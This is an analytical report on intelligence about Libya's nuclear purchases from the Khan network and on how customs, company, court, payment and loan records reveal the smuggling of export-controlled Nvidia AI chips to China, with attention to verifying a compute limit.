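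Even with good information about Libya's purchases, US analysts misjudged when it could build its first bomb. Before 1999 they had thought Libya too incompetent to build a working weapon, and a National Intelligence Estimate that year, the formal joint judgement of the US agencies, put the earliest date at 2015. After reports of new purchases, the December 2001 estimate moved that date to 2007. Analysts assumed that Libya would get foreign help, and the CIA separately warned that technical problems could cause delays. They estimated when Libya could have a warhead, but not how likely that was.

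The commission blames the error partly on the quantity of procurement intelligence. Collectors had gathered so much about what Libya was buying that analysts may have given it too much weight, and few analysts knew enough about Libyan science and industry to judge whether the country could make the equipment work. In January 2004, IAEA inspectors found the P-2 components boxed and unopened. Unlike those components, an AI server arrives as a finished machine, so an analyst could infer more about capability from its delivery, though its owner still needs people who can run it and a data centre with enough power.

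The agencies were also less sure where some goods came from than what they were. According to the WMD Commission, analysts at the US Department of Energy announced in February 2005 that they believed Libya's uranium hexafluoride had come from North Korea. Dawn had reported in May 2004 that Libya denied buying nuclear material there. The denial could have been sincere but wrong, since Libya bought through middlemen who might not have told it the source.

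Albright was much harsher when the program first became public. Zawya (2004) quotes him in January calling it "a major intelligence failure", while a senior US official replied in the same article that Washington had known about Libya's efforts. The commission's comparison supports the official on the main purchases, though it relied on secret reporting that Albright could not have seen. His criticism of export controls was better supported, since they had let the network supply Libya for years. Libya's declarations also contained some surprises about the nuclear program, but the commission discussed them only in its classified report, so outsiders cannot tell how much the agencies had missed.

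### Why Libya gave up its weapons

Pavitt said that Muammar Qadhafi, Libya's leader, had "no option" but to abandon his weapons. The WMD Commission made a weaker claim, calling the operations behind the seizure a "critical factor" in Libya's decision to open its programs to inspection. Its source for this was an interview with officials from the CIA, which had carried out the operations.

The order of events does not fit Pavitt's claim well. Libya approached Britain about its weapons in March 2003, about six months before the seizure, and secret talks with the British and Americans followed. The seizure in October therefore cannot have prompted the approach. The commission also reports that some US political analysts had already come to see giving up these weapons as a natural next step in Qadhafi's efforts to improve relations with the West. A CIA team set up to test unconventional ideas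 wrote a paper on the possibility, dated July 2003.

Qadhafi had strong economic reasons to negotiate. He had been trying to end Libya's isolation since the late 1990s, and he wanted foreign investment, especially from the United States. SIPRI's *Libya’s renunciation of nuclear, biological* records that the remaining sanctions were lifted in 2004, after Libya renounced its weapons, although some US measures linked to terrorism continued. The invasion of Iraq began in the same month that Libya approached Britain, and the British inquiry of 2004 judged that the war had probably sped up a process already under way. Khan's equipment had also brought Libya no closer to a bomb it could build, and the WMD Commission lists this lack of progress among the possible reasons Libya gave up its program.

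Libya might still not have disarmed without the seizure. The UN suspended its sanctions in 1999, after Libya handed over two suspects in the bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, and a US official told Zawya that Libya's nuclear efforts then increased. Libya was still importing centrifuge parts while it talked to the British and Americans in 2003. Qadhafi may well have hoped to end the sanctions and keep the weapons. If so, the seizure made that much harder, because it showed him that the British and Americans knew what he was still buying.

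The seizure also gave the Americans and British physical evidence to show the Libyans. Citing an informant may get that person killed, and the other side can call the information false. Wooden crates with a factory's logo on them are harder to deny and reveal less about the source. The two governments confronted Libyan officials with the find while Libya was still deciding whether to admit everything. American and British specialists first visited Libyan weapons sites later that October.

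The wider intelligence helped during those visits. Tenet said that when the Libyans offered to show their Scud-B missiles, the visitors also asked to see the longer-range Scud-Cs. He said the Libyans produced their weapon design only after the CIA had convinced them that it knew the program was meant to make weapons. The British parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee concluded in June 2004 that Libya had tried to hide its programs and failed. Visitors who already know some of the answers can test whether a declaration is honest, and a host who does not know which answers they have risks being caught with every omission. The same method would work equally well for a declaration of AI chips, provided the inspectors had independent information about some of the purchases.

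By January 2004, IAEA inspectors had counted and sealed the most sensitive components and were reporting rapid progress and a high level of cooperation (IAEA, 2004). It is difficult to say how much of this cooperation was due to the seizure, because Libya also needed to satisfy the inspectors if it wanted the remaining sanctions lifted. Libya gave the inspectors quick access, but its account of the past still left out its earliest dealings with Khan.

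The seizure probably hastened Libya's disclosure and made it more complete, but nobody has shown that it caused the decision to negotiate, or that Qadhafi would have kept his centrifuges if the BBC China had reached Libya. Settling the matter would take records of his discussions with his advisers that autumn, and none have been published.

The seizure's effect on Khan's network is clearer. RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux?*, written for the twentieth anniversary, ranks it among the most consequential counterproliferation interdictions ever, and what happened to the suppliers best supports that judgement. The crates led the Malaysian police to SCOPE and Tahir, and Libya's disclosures then exposed much of the rest of the network. But the seizure was only one of several pressures. According to a talk published by the Carnegie Council (2006), Tenet had confronted Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf,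 with details of Khan's activities in a New York hotel a few months before Libya's announcement. Khan remained in business until late January 2004, when a telephone call to Musharraf from Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, signalled the end of Khan's career. On 4 February Khan apologised on Pakistani television and admitted that he had instigated many of the reported activities.

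## Reading company registers, customs records and shipping routes

The agencies that pursued Khan had informants, recordings and satellites. Much of the public research on AI chip diversion relies on company registers, customs data, notices of government purchases and court files, all of which anyone can download or buy. Researchers link these records by matching details that appear in more than one of them.

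### What the records contain

| Record | What an analyst can learn | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|
| Company register | Directors, address, date of incorporation, shareholders, share transfers | The beneficial owner, if the named shareholder is a nominee holding the shares for someone else |
| Commercial customs data | Shipper, consignee, product code, description, quantity, declared value | Serial numbers, the end user, and all trade of countries that publish no shipment data |
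| Procurement notice | A public buyer, its specification, the price and the winning supplier | Proof of delivery, the supplier's own source, purchases by private companies |
| Court file | Invoices, messages and bank transfers that investigators could compel people to hand over | Anything outside the case and, early on, the defence's answer |

Registers differ in how much they make public. Hong Kong and Singapore list directors and shareholders. Both also require companies to record who really controls them, but only officials can see that information. The public part may still contain something odd, such as the name of a realtor, which has no obvious need for AI chips. Maruccia reports in *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* that US prosecutors allege a company called Janford Realtor acted as a front for chip exports.

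Some governments release or sell individual customs declarations, which private firms compile into searchable databases. The United States releases names from ships' manifests but not from air cargo, and AI servers often travel by air. Singapore and Hong Kong publish only totals by product and country. The international product code for a server covers ordinary office machines as well as racks of H100s, so analysts search the written description for a model number. If the exporter wrote only "computer parts", the search misses the shipment. None of these databases shows whether the exporter had a licence.

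The address on an invoice may not be where the goods went, even when everyone is honest. Singapore accounted for 18% of Nvidia's revenue in the year the company reported in February 2025, but the Singapore government said only 1% of Nvidia's chips physically came there, according to Reuters' *Singapore charges one more individual with AI chip fraud*. Nvidia has since started reporting revenue by the location of customers' headquarters, which also doesn't show where the chips are. The change added $7.9 billion to the 2024 billings attributed to Chinese-headquartered customers, according to International Business Times UK's *Two of NVIDIA's Top US Partners With Access to Its Most Advanced*.

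### From a customs entry to a company

All Eyes on Wagner (2025), an open-source research group, found six shipments of A100s (the H100's predecessor) and H100s, worth $642,060 in total, that it believed were going to two Chinese companies. In one case, trade data from July and October 2024 showed Etron Vietnam Technologies shipping eight A100s and then 16 more to ELB International in Hong Kong. The researchers looked up the Vietnamese firm with an electronics trade association and found a link to the website of a Chinese company, Etron Global. They then checked ELB's incorporation in Hong Kong. Other trade data showed A100s reaching Vietnam from Nvidia's Singapore branch via Taiwan.

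The shipments are the best-supported part of this chain, because customs declarations list the parties and the quantities. The connection to China through Etron rests on a shared website, which suggests a common business but does not show who owns the Vietnamese firm. The shipments end in Hong Kong, so they don't show who used the 24 chips. The user's identity may not matter for an export offence, because sending A100s to Hong Kong without a licence would be enough. According to a US Department of Justice court filing, the US controls cover Hong Kong as well as mainland China.

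C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that traces illicit trade, worked in the other direction, from buyers to suppliers, for a New York Times investigation in 2024. It searched more than 100,000 Chinese procurement documents, identified 12 state-affiliated buyers of restricted Nvidia chips, and then used trade records to look for their likely suppliers. One Vietnamese company appeared to be importing servers from Taiwan marked as containing restricted chips, and had sent "similar" hardware to a consignee in Beijing. Customs data can rarely show more than similarity, because an analyst can match the model, quantity and date but needs serial numbers to show that the servers leaving Vietnam were the ones that had arrived.

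### Covert Compute

The most detailed study of this kind is *Covert Compute*, which C4ADS (2026) published on 9 September. It combines Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate data. C4ADS has an American perspective, and according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*, the US government provides most of its funding.

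The best-known figure comes from C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), a fact sheet from the same investigation. It reports that universities and research institutes in at least six cities bought at least 56 restricted chips for 11.9 million yuan ($1.7 million), under Chinese procurement contracts dated 1 July 2025 to 15 January 2026. The chips were often a small item in a large order covering many products, and the sellers were often regional resellers with no established licence to sell Nvidia products. For example, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, bought four A100s for a communications platform from a supplier that was not an authorised Nvidia distributor.

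The other examples in the fact sheet are weaker evidence of AI chip purchases. Peking University's health science centre bought equipment including an Nvidia network switch, which is also subject to export controls, but its entry lists no AI chip. Minzu University's entry lists only a "facial recognition server". Shanghai Maritime University wanted two A800s and ten gaming cards but had not yet awarded the contract.

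C4ADS also found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The six-month window does not apply to these shipments. Tom's Hardware reports that two Hong Kong companies dominated the imports. One was ELB International, and the other traded $8.7 million of chips on a single day in March 2025. If that trade is part of the $13.4 million, it makes up almost two-thirds of the total, and the total would depend heavily on a few declarations. Some of the expensive shipments had suspiciously round values and no recorded weight or freight cost, which is reason to suspect the shipments and also to distrust their declared values. Some of the shipments may have been innocent, since Vietnam has plants that test chips.

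ELB's appearance in both studies is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the two groups may have found it in the same customs entries.

The largest sum in the study, $4.6 billion, is the value of Nvidia hardware that the Singapore company Megaspeed imported from 2022 to 2025. C4ADS examined the company because its hidden owners may have ties to China. Tom's Hardware treats the entire sum as chips reaching China, but C4ADS does not claim that in its summary. Adding the $4.6 billion to the other two figures would make the total for documented diversion about 300 times as large.

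C4ADS believes its findings "almost certainly understate" the true volume. Its procurement records cover a short period, and it counted only chips that a document named. Private companies do not publish tenders, so their purchases are missing too. For scale, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled to China through 2025.

The 56 chips are almost certainly an undercount of restricted chips bought in China, but they could include some that entered the country legally. A notice records a sale inside China but doesn't show when the chip was imported. Nvidia could lawfully sell A100s there until October 2022 and A800s for about a year after that, and an owner could have resold either kind in 2025.

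The business-intelligence firm WireScreen has studied a larger set of notices with the same limitation. The A100 appeared in 177 of them, the A800 in 70, the H100 in 58 and the H800 in 17. Thubron's *China's military obtained Nvidia chips despite US export controls, report claims* describes about 500 records from 2019 to 2025 in which Chinese military units sought Nvidia products, often only a single eight-chip server. WireScreen's analyst said the data showed "directly and irrefutably" that US technology was equipping the Chinese military. That claim is strongest where a notice names both the chip and the winning supplier, since the records do not prove that every attempt succeeded. Nvidia replied that a few dozen second-hand chips would not power advanced military AI. The Wire China found that at least 23 of Nvidia's partners in China had won bids to supply organisations on the Entity List,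 but the records did not show that every deal included Nvidia products.

### Operation Gatekeeper

The next case began with sales inside the United States. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company Hao Global pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export. According to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, he and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. More than $50 million of the funding came from China.

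According to The Wire China, Hsu bought his chips from Lenovo and told its compliance staff that the first batch was for a user in the United States. That batch, 60 circuit boards with up to eight H100s each, went by courier from North Carolina through New York and Singapore to Hong Kong. The real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. For a second order, Hsu named an AI company in Thailand as the end user, but BIS agents detained the goods in Atlanta in February 2025. Later shipments went through warehouses around New York. Prosecutors allege that workers there, directed by Fanyue Gong, covered Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. The shipping papers allegedly described the chips as generic computer parts.

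Customs data could have revealed very little of this. The purchase from Lenovo was a domestic sale, and a search for chip models would have missed the misdescribed exports. Federal agents learned of the warehouse operation in May 2025, when someone told them about pallets of chips in New Jersey. An undercover agent visited, and BIS quietly removed the goods. The smugglers thought thieves had taken them and offered $1 million for their return. Prosecutors allege that Benlin Yuan, who ran the US subsidiary of a Beijing data-centre company, organised the team that came to inspect the chips before payment. Federal agents watched the inspection on surveillance cameras.

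Public records were more useful for identifying the customer. Court documents name a Hong Kong logistics company, Fortune Global, and the company register lists Wang Lei as its sole owner. The Wire China found that whoever set up Fortune Global's website used an email address belonging to Shengda, a logistics company in Shenzhen. One of Fortune Global's suppliers also described the company as a Shengda subsidiary in a regulatory filing. These two unrelated records contradicted what the register suggested. Shengda did not reply to questions, and Fortune Global's website went offline after The Wire China contacted Shengda.

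The $160 million includes attempted exports, so it doesn't measure what reached China. The court documents record the first batch's route all the way to Hong Kong. That batch contained at most 480 chips and cost $10.8 million. Authorities seized more than $50 million in chips and cash over the whole investigation.

The court set Hsu's sentencing for 18 February 2026. Gong and Yuan pleaded not guilty and were awaiting a jury trial in Houston in early 2026. Nothing in the court documents indicates that Lenovo took part, and Lenovo says Hsu falsified his paperwork. Gatekeeper may not have been an isolated case. On 1 October 2026 federal agents arrested the owner of a California technology company on charges of smuggling more than $300 million of servers to China, according to the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026).

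### Singapore's 917 servers

Singapore's investigation also began with an anonymous tip. Police raids followed, and in February 2025 prosecutors charged three men with fraud: Alan Wei and Aaron Woon of the Aperia Group, a Singapore technology business, and Li Ming, who controlled a company called Luxuriate Your Life. They charged Aperia's finance chief, Jenny Lim, in April 2026 and four companies that July. They allege that between November 2023 and February 2025 the three Aperia executives told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of servers it bought, as The Straits Times' *Nvidia chips case* reports.

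The figure of 917 servers comes from the newest charges, which prosecutors brought in November 2026. They concern Shi Bingzhe and two companies, Superphi and NJ Global Financial, that bought the servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions. CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* reports that Shi faces one charge per transaction, for allegedly consenting to the companies laundering the proceeds of Aperia's fraud.

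No defendant in the Singapore server case faces an export-control charge. Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but it does prosecute fraud, according to Infobae's *Singapur acusa a un quinto implicado en el caso de los servidores* (2026). Prosecutors must prove that the defendants lied to the suppliers, but they do not need to prove that any chips reached China. In March 2025 the home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said the servers had gone on to Malaysia, but that he did not know whether it was their final destination. Trails often end this way because the first sale and shipment leave ordinary records, while records of later ones are held in another country or do not exist.

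The number of AI chips involved is also unclear. The authorities have not claimed that all 917 servers held Nvidia processors, and Fakti.bg's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore* puts the servers' total value at just over $100 million, or about $110,000 each. Hsu paid Lenovo $180,000 for each board of H100s alone, so many of the Singapore machines were probably less powerful than a standard eight-H100 server. At eight chips per server, the total would be about 7,300, but the true number may be far lower.

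Wei's lawyer has called the charges mistaken, and Shi's lawyer says his client is cooperating. All five individual cases are pending, and Shi and the two companies are due back in court on 4 January 2027.

### The Keelung indictment

Prosecutors in the Taiwanese port city of Keelung have accounted for all 130 servers in one order. The servers contain Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip barred from sale to China. The buyers allegedly told Super Micro that they would install all of them in a rented server facility in Taiwan, but prosecutors say that 74 reached Chinese customers. Associated Press' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026) gives the alleged routes: 50 went through Indonesia, 16 went directly to China, and eight went through Japan and Hong Kong. The other 56 never left Taiwan. Taipei Times (2026) reports that the defendants meant to send them to a company in Japan,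 but customs officers noticed irregularities and stopped the export.

At the usual eight chips per server, the 74 servers would hold 592 B300s. This figure is more reliable than any from Singapore or Gatekeeper because investigators started from a known order and could check where each part of it went, but it covers only that order.

The investigation became public in May 2026, when a court ordered the detention of three men over allegedly forged documents (Focus Taiwan's *Three detained over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips to Hong Kong*). On 24 August prosecutors charged eight people with forgery and breach of trust, and a ninth with siphoning money from a distributor. The eight include a manager at Nvidia's Taiwan unit and two people from Super Micro's Taiwan unit. Prosecutors write that company staff must visit the customer for any purchase of more than eight such servers, and they call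 the Nvidia manager the "key figure" in authorising the release of the chips. If that is right, the false paperwork worked partly because someone responsible for checking it was involved.

Nvidia said it would work with the authorities to resolve the allegations. Super Micro said its cooperation with investigators led to the arrests of its two former employees. Prosecutors want the maximum five-year sentence for four of the nine, who were awaiting trial at the last public report, in August. *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in a separate US case over Super Micro servers, one man has pleaded guilty and the company's co-founder denies the charges.

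### Aivres and lawful purchases

Trade records have revealed the most about sales that may be entirely legal. Court filings describe Aivres Systems, a California server maker formerly called Inspur Systems, as an indirect subsidiary of IEIT Systems, part of the Chinese Inspur group. The US put Inspur Group and some of its affiliates on the Entity List in March 2023, but not Aivres. According to International Business Times UK, trade records show that Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026, including about $3 billion of computers with Blackwell chips. The recipients included two companies in Malaysia that provide cloud computing to Alibaba and ByteDance.

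Tom's Hardware's *Two Californian Nvidia AI chip customers are really Chinese-owned*, which summarises a CBS News investigation, calls Aivres a front. The word doesn't fit the published evidence very well, because Aivres's ownership is stated in court filings and Nvidia lists it as a partner. The trade records do not establish that restricted chips illegally reached China, and none of these reports mentions a criminal charge against the company.

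Smuggling involves breaking a rule, usually by exporting without a required licence or lying to avoid the requirement. Nvidia's sale to Aivres, a California company, was not an export. The Entity List does not cover Aivres while BIS's affiliates rule is suspended, and Aivres might fall below that rule's 50% ownership threshold even if it were in force. PC Gamer's *The WSJ says it's tracked how 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips ended up*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Inspur owns only a third of Aivres's parent. The rule could still cover Aivres if another company in the ownership chain is also listed.

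The Journal traced one of these sales to its user. Aivres sold 32 server racks, with about 2,300 Blackwell chips, to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat for around $100 million. Aivres had already helped Indosat secure a customer for them, the Shanghai AI startup INF Tech. The racks probably stayed in Indonesia, with INF using them remotely. PC Gamer writes that the servers went to China, but this is hard to reconcile with the rest of its account, in which INF is Indosat's client and export lawyers consider the arrangement consistent with the US rules.

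INF said it does no military research and complies with the export controls. Indosat's chief executive said all foreign customers, whether American or Chinese, go through the same regulation. Aivres did not respond to the Journal.

Under the November 2026 rule, the same sale to Indosat would need a licence. If INF uses all 2,300 chips, it is renting about seven times the rule's threshold for computing power. Customs records could help inspectors find the chips, but a compute limit in the treaty would have to specify which country's total they count towards, because an Indonesian company owns the racks and a Chinese company uses them.

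## Following the payments

The imaginary order of a hundred H100 servers would cost around $30 million. A broker can relabel the crates and split them among several flights, but someone still has to pay a distributor, which will normally want dollars. That payment usually goes through banks, which keep records for years.

### How the money moves

Suppose the trading company in the third country has its account at a local bank. That bank cannot deliver dollars to the distributor by itself, so it instructs its correspondent, a larger bank in New York where it holds an account, to make the payment. The New York bank deducts the dollars from that account and sends them to the distributor's bank. Its staff have probably never dealt with the trading company. They can see two company names, two addresses, the amount and perhaps a one-line purpose such as "IT equipment, invoice 4471".

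The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets global standards against money laundering. Its *Complex Proliferation Financing and Sanctions Evasion Schemes* (2025) identifies the lack of information in wire transfers as a weakness. These transfers move money quickly but typically include little information about a payment's purpose and few supporting documents.

A bank learns more about a sale when the buyer uses a letter of credit. The buyer's bank promises to pay once the seller presents certain papers, such as an invoice and a bill of lading, which describe the goods. Bank staff check these papers against each other but don't inspect the goods, so the papers may describe a sale that never happened. Iran Watch's *Alaska Man Charged with Conspiring to Provide Unlawful Services to Iran* summarises an indictment alleging that a group used fictitious transactions to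 move about $1 billion of Iranian money out of restricted accounts in South Korea. Many traders instead sell on open account, where the seller ships first and the buyer pays later by ordinary wire, and the bank may learn nothing about the goods.

Buyers can avoid the banks by paying in cash. According to Tahir, Iran paid the $3 million for Khan's used centrifuges in Emirati banknotes, which arrived in two briefcases. Cash would be awkward for the server order, since $30 million in hundred-dollar notes weighs about 300 kilograms and a large distributor would not accept it. States can also barter, which leaves no payment to trace. Western analysts have long suspected that Pakistan gave North Korea centrifuge technology in return for missiles, which Pakistan denies.

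### Lawful money in ordinary amounts

Banks built most of their monitoring to catch money launderers, who need to make the proceeds of a crime look legitimate. A compliance officer can ask where the money came from, and a launderer may have no good answer. But the money for a covert purchase often comes from a government budget or a profitable company. The purchase is illegal because of where the goods are going, which the bank usually can't see.

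The amounts don't help much either. A drug dealer's restaurant may deposit more cash than it could earn from meals, but a trading company that pays the market price for pumps or servers looks like any other trading company. FATF notes that proliferation-finance investigators depend more than money-laundering investigators do on intelligence about possible export-control and sanctions violations. They usually need to be told that a company is suspect before its payments look suspicious.

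### What the rules require of banks

There are two kinds of UN rules. The Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 in April 2004, less than three months after Khan's televised confession. It requires every state to outlaw the financing of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons for non-state actors. Private suppliers like those in Khan's network are an obvious target. States must also control financial services connected with the export of related goods.

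The other kind is sanctions on particular countries. Resolution 1718 of 2006 and its successors require states to freeze the assets of listed people and organisations in North Korea's weapons programs. Later resolutions told states to close North Korean bank offices and expel the bankers. Enforcement has been patchy. FATF counted more than 50 North Korean banking representatives working abroad in mid-2024. That year the UN also lost its panel of experts on these sanctions. Many governments had used the panel's reports to assess their own risks.

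The Security Council first imposed similar financial sanctions on Iran in Resolution 1737. The sanctions on people and companies linked to the nuclear program lapsed in October 2023 under the 2015 nuclear deal. Britain, France and Germany used the deal's procedure to restore UN sanctions in September 2025, but Russia and China do not accept that the restored sanctions are in force.

FATF turns the asset freezes into a standard, Recommendation 7, and assesses how well countries apply it. By April 2025, FATF and its regional partners had assessed 194 countries. They found that only 26 had fully compliant rules on paper, and judged that only 16% were applying the sanctions effectively.

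These UN lists cover people and companies connected with the North Korean and Iranian programs, not ordinary Chinese AI companies, so a bank could comply with every UN rule and still process the payment for a smuggled H200. The relevant law is mostly American. US export rules forbid anyone, including a bank, to finance a sale knowing that it violates the controls, but a compliance officer who sees only the description "IT equipment" will rarely know that the sale is a violation.

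US banks must also send suspicious-activity reports to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). In November 2023 FinCEN and BIS issued a joint alert on the evasion of export controls worldwide. It lists warning signs and asks banks to put the term "FIN-2023-GLOBALEXPORT" in their reports so that investigators can find them. The alert is not specific to AI chips. According to FATF, banks have used this term less than an earlier one for Russia, mainly because the US restrictions on Russia and Belarus are broader and easier to recognise in a payment. The country's name may be enough for a bank to question a payment involving Russia, but to spot an illegal purchase of AI chips the bank also has to know which server the customer bought, since the same Chinese company can lawfully buy many others.

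### Libya's suppliers and Li Fangwei's dollars

Little is public about how Libya paid Khan's network, beyond the reported total of $100 million and what a few suppliers earned. The Malaysian factory's order was worth about $3.4 million, roughly 3% of that total. An investigator who found the order would have had no way to tell how much more Libya was paying.

The factory's bank would have had little reason to question payments from Dubai traders for metal components. British intelligence knew which banks the network used, but the government has not published what it found in the accounts.

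The US case against the Chinese businessman Li Fangwei, also known as Karl Lee, is much better documented because he used dollars. The U.S. Department of Justice says his companies sold metals and components to Iran and that he was a principal contributor to its ballistic missile program. The Treasury sanctioned his main company, LIMMT, in 2006 and Li himself in 2009. Either listing should have stopped him from using the US financial system. Prosecutors allege that he kept using it through front companies, making more than 165 dollar transactions worth over $8.5 million between 2006 and the spring of 2014.

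That is an average of about $50,000 per transaction and 20 transactions a year. Neither figure would stand out at a bank that clears dollars for foreign manufacturers. Names were not much use as clues because Li had many of them. An earlier indictment in Manhattan had 118 counts and listed seven aliases, which the Criminal Law Library Blog reproduces. Addresses were a better clue, since many of his front companies used LIMMT's address or a close variant of it. Software that checks only names against the sanctions list would miss that.

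The use of dollars also allowed prosecutors to seize money. The front companies kept their money at banks in China, where US agents could not seize it, but those banks held dollars in correspondent accounts in the United States. US law allows the government to take an equivalent sum from a foreign bank's American account if there is probable cause to believe the bank holds forfeitable money overseas. Investigators took $6,895,000 this way, without accusing any of the banks of wrongdoing.

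Li was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges, and China's Foreign Ministry rejected them, as RFE/RL reported. Iran Watch's *Karl Lee's Network Lives On* describes a 2023 film with evidence that he is in a Chinese prison. It also describes a later US indictment of another man in the network, Qiao, who allegedly made two wire transfers of several thousand dollars each, in 2020 and 2021, in connection with a graphite sale. The payments revealed another front company, the recipient of both, which had not previously appeared in open sources as part of the network.

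### The realtor that bought chips

Prosecutors in Florida allege that two Chinese companies wired payments for Nvidia chips to Janford Realtor, the supposed property firm in Tampa, and to an electronics company in Alabama that supplied Janford with the chips. The indictment lists nine transfers of between $237,248 and $1,150,000, according to *Tech company CTO and others indicted for exporting Nvidia chips to China* (Brodkin, 2025). *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2025) reports that the money from China came to more than $3.89 million and that Janford never did any real-estate business.

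Janford's name may have helped, because foreign buyers send money to Florida for houses. Large wires from China to a realtor could have looked more natural than the same wires to a new electronics trader. Janford's purchases of electronics would have looked odder than the wires.

The total doesn't show how many chips the defendants sent, because the published summaries don match particular wires to particular chips, and Brodkin reports that the defendants also allegedly paid each other commissions. They allegedly exported 400 A100s through Malaysia and Thailand between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement then stopped two more exports, one of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers with H100s and the other of 50 H200s. A prosecutor doesn't need to work out how many chips the money bought. US law treats sending money into the country to promote certain crimes as money laundering,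 even if the money was legally obtained, and the wires tie named companies in China to the alleged purchases.

The four defendants were arrested in November 2025, and the charges are unproven. A lawyer for Hon Ning Ho, one of Janford's owners, declined to comment to The Edge Singapore. Brian Raymond, who ran the Alabama company, did not respond to Fortune (2025), which could not reach the other two defendants.

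According to the US Department of Justice, Hsu's company Hao Global received at least $50 million from China. That is about 13 times as much, and at the $180,000 a board that Hsu paid Lenovo, it would buy about 2,200 H100s. Investigators can use such an estimate as a rough check on a smuggler's claims, but some of the money presumably went to commissions and freight, and Hsu also dealt in H200s.

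### Tax invoices and collateral

Chinese financial records can show what hardware was sold. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs*, invoices from China's State Taxation Administration show that Sharetronic Data Technology, which sells and rents AI servers, sold about $92 million of restricted servers to a subsidiary in Shenzhen. The sale consisted of 276 Super Micro servers and 32 Dell servers, at an average price of about $300,000 each. The Super Micro model is built for eight H100s or H200s. If all 308 servers held eight chips each, the sale included about 2,460 chips.

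Chinese companies have a reason to describe goods properly on these invoices, because business buyers use them to claim back value-added tax. An invoice that lists only "computer parts" could cause trouble with the tax office. But the invoices do not establish exactly which chips the servers contained or where Sharetronic got them. And because the buyer was a subsidiary, the $92 million may never have left the group. It is the amount one company in the group charged another, which may differ from what anyone paid abroad.

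Loan records come from a similar conflict of interests. A smuggler who wants customs officers to think a crate is dull must persuade a lender that its contents are valuable to borrow against them. The lender wants a description clear enough to identify the equipment if the borrower stops paying, and it registers its claim so that nobody else can lend against the same machines. Borrowing against chips is not unusual in itself, and the Financial Times' *Inside the murky new AI chip economy* describes cloud providers in other countries doing so to buy more chips.

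Reuters searched the Chinese central bank's registry of such claims and found filings involving companies connected to the family and associates of Alice Huang, founder of the Singapore company Megaspeed (The Straits Times, *Alice Huang-linked firms listed US$270 million in AI servers in China*). The filings cover up to 764 AI servers and modules valued at $270 million, plus $31 million of networking equipment. Century Litong, a computer-rental company, made five leasing deals covering up to 512 of the servers from May to December 2024. The other 252 are "modules" that a related company pledged to Ping An Bank in April 2026.

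One of the filings includes enough detail, perhaps by accident, to estimate the speed of each chip. It covers 128 servers with eight graphics processors each, or 1,024 in all, with a combined computing power of "989 PFLOPs". That is about 966 trillion operations a second per chip, within 3% of the H100's rated 989 trillion, which strongly suggests H100-class chips. But the H200 and H800 have the same rated speed, and H800s could have entered China legally before the 2023 rule.

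Reuters writes that the records do not establish that the servers held prohibited chips or show how they entered China. The $270 million is the value of equipment in financing deals, not a total for purchases. Some of the deals may cover the same machines, and a borrower has an incentive to inflate the value. Century Litong and Nvidia did not respond to Reuters, which could not reach Alice Huang. Megaspeed, which the US put on a trade blacklist on 23 November 2026, denies wrongdoing and says Huang left in August 2025.

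Loan papers can include hardware details that customs records lack, as they did for another borrower, Shanghai Kezhan. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, a Bloomberg report, found that the company received an $11 million air shipment from Malaysia in May 2025. The customs document described it as "storage chassis". Someone searching customs data for Nvidia's products would have missed it, although the tariff code was the one for computing servers and the price, $264,108 per unit, was far too high for a chassis. In its loan papers, Shanghai Kezhan described 32 servers with H200s and one with Nvidia's newer GB200. The price would fit the H200 servers, but nothing published ties them to that shipment.

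In late 2025, Shanghai Kezhan used the GB200 server to help obtain 90 million yuan from a leasing firm owned by a Shanghai government agency. Another company's filing included the serial number of a GB300 rack, which reporters could trace to its manufacturer. Bloomberg concludes that some Chinese lenders, including ones with government ties, knew restricted hardware was entering the country. These lenders certainly knew what hardware they were lending against, but it is less clear whether they had asked about US licences. Even complete access to these filings would not reveal a buyer that pays from its own funds, as a ministry or a rich technology company might.

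### Payments that investigators miss

Most of these trails depend on the buyer using dollars or wanting credit. A Chinese laboratory that buys smuggled chips from a local reseller in yuan can pay entirely through Chinese banks. FATF reports that some states are exploring alternatives to SWIFT, the main messaging network for international bank payments, to avoid contact with institutions that enforce sanctions. Buyers can also pay in cryptocurrency, though investigators can follow payments on a public blockchain if they can work out who controls the accounts.

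Someone up the chain usually still has to pay a foreign manufacturer, but that payment may be entirely lawful. A cloud company in Malaysia might buy servers openly and later move them to a sister company in China, and the group can record the move in its own accounts without a bank transfer. The same problem would arise in enforcing a compute limit. At the price Hsu paid, 100,000 undeclared H100s would cost more than $2 billion, but spending on that scale might not stand out. Aivres alone exported $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia in under two years, apparently in the open. To spot a violation, a bank would need to know what happened to the machines after the sale.

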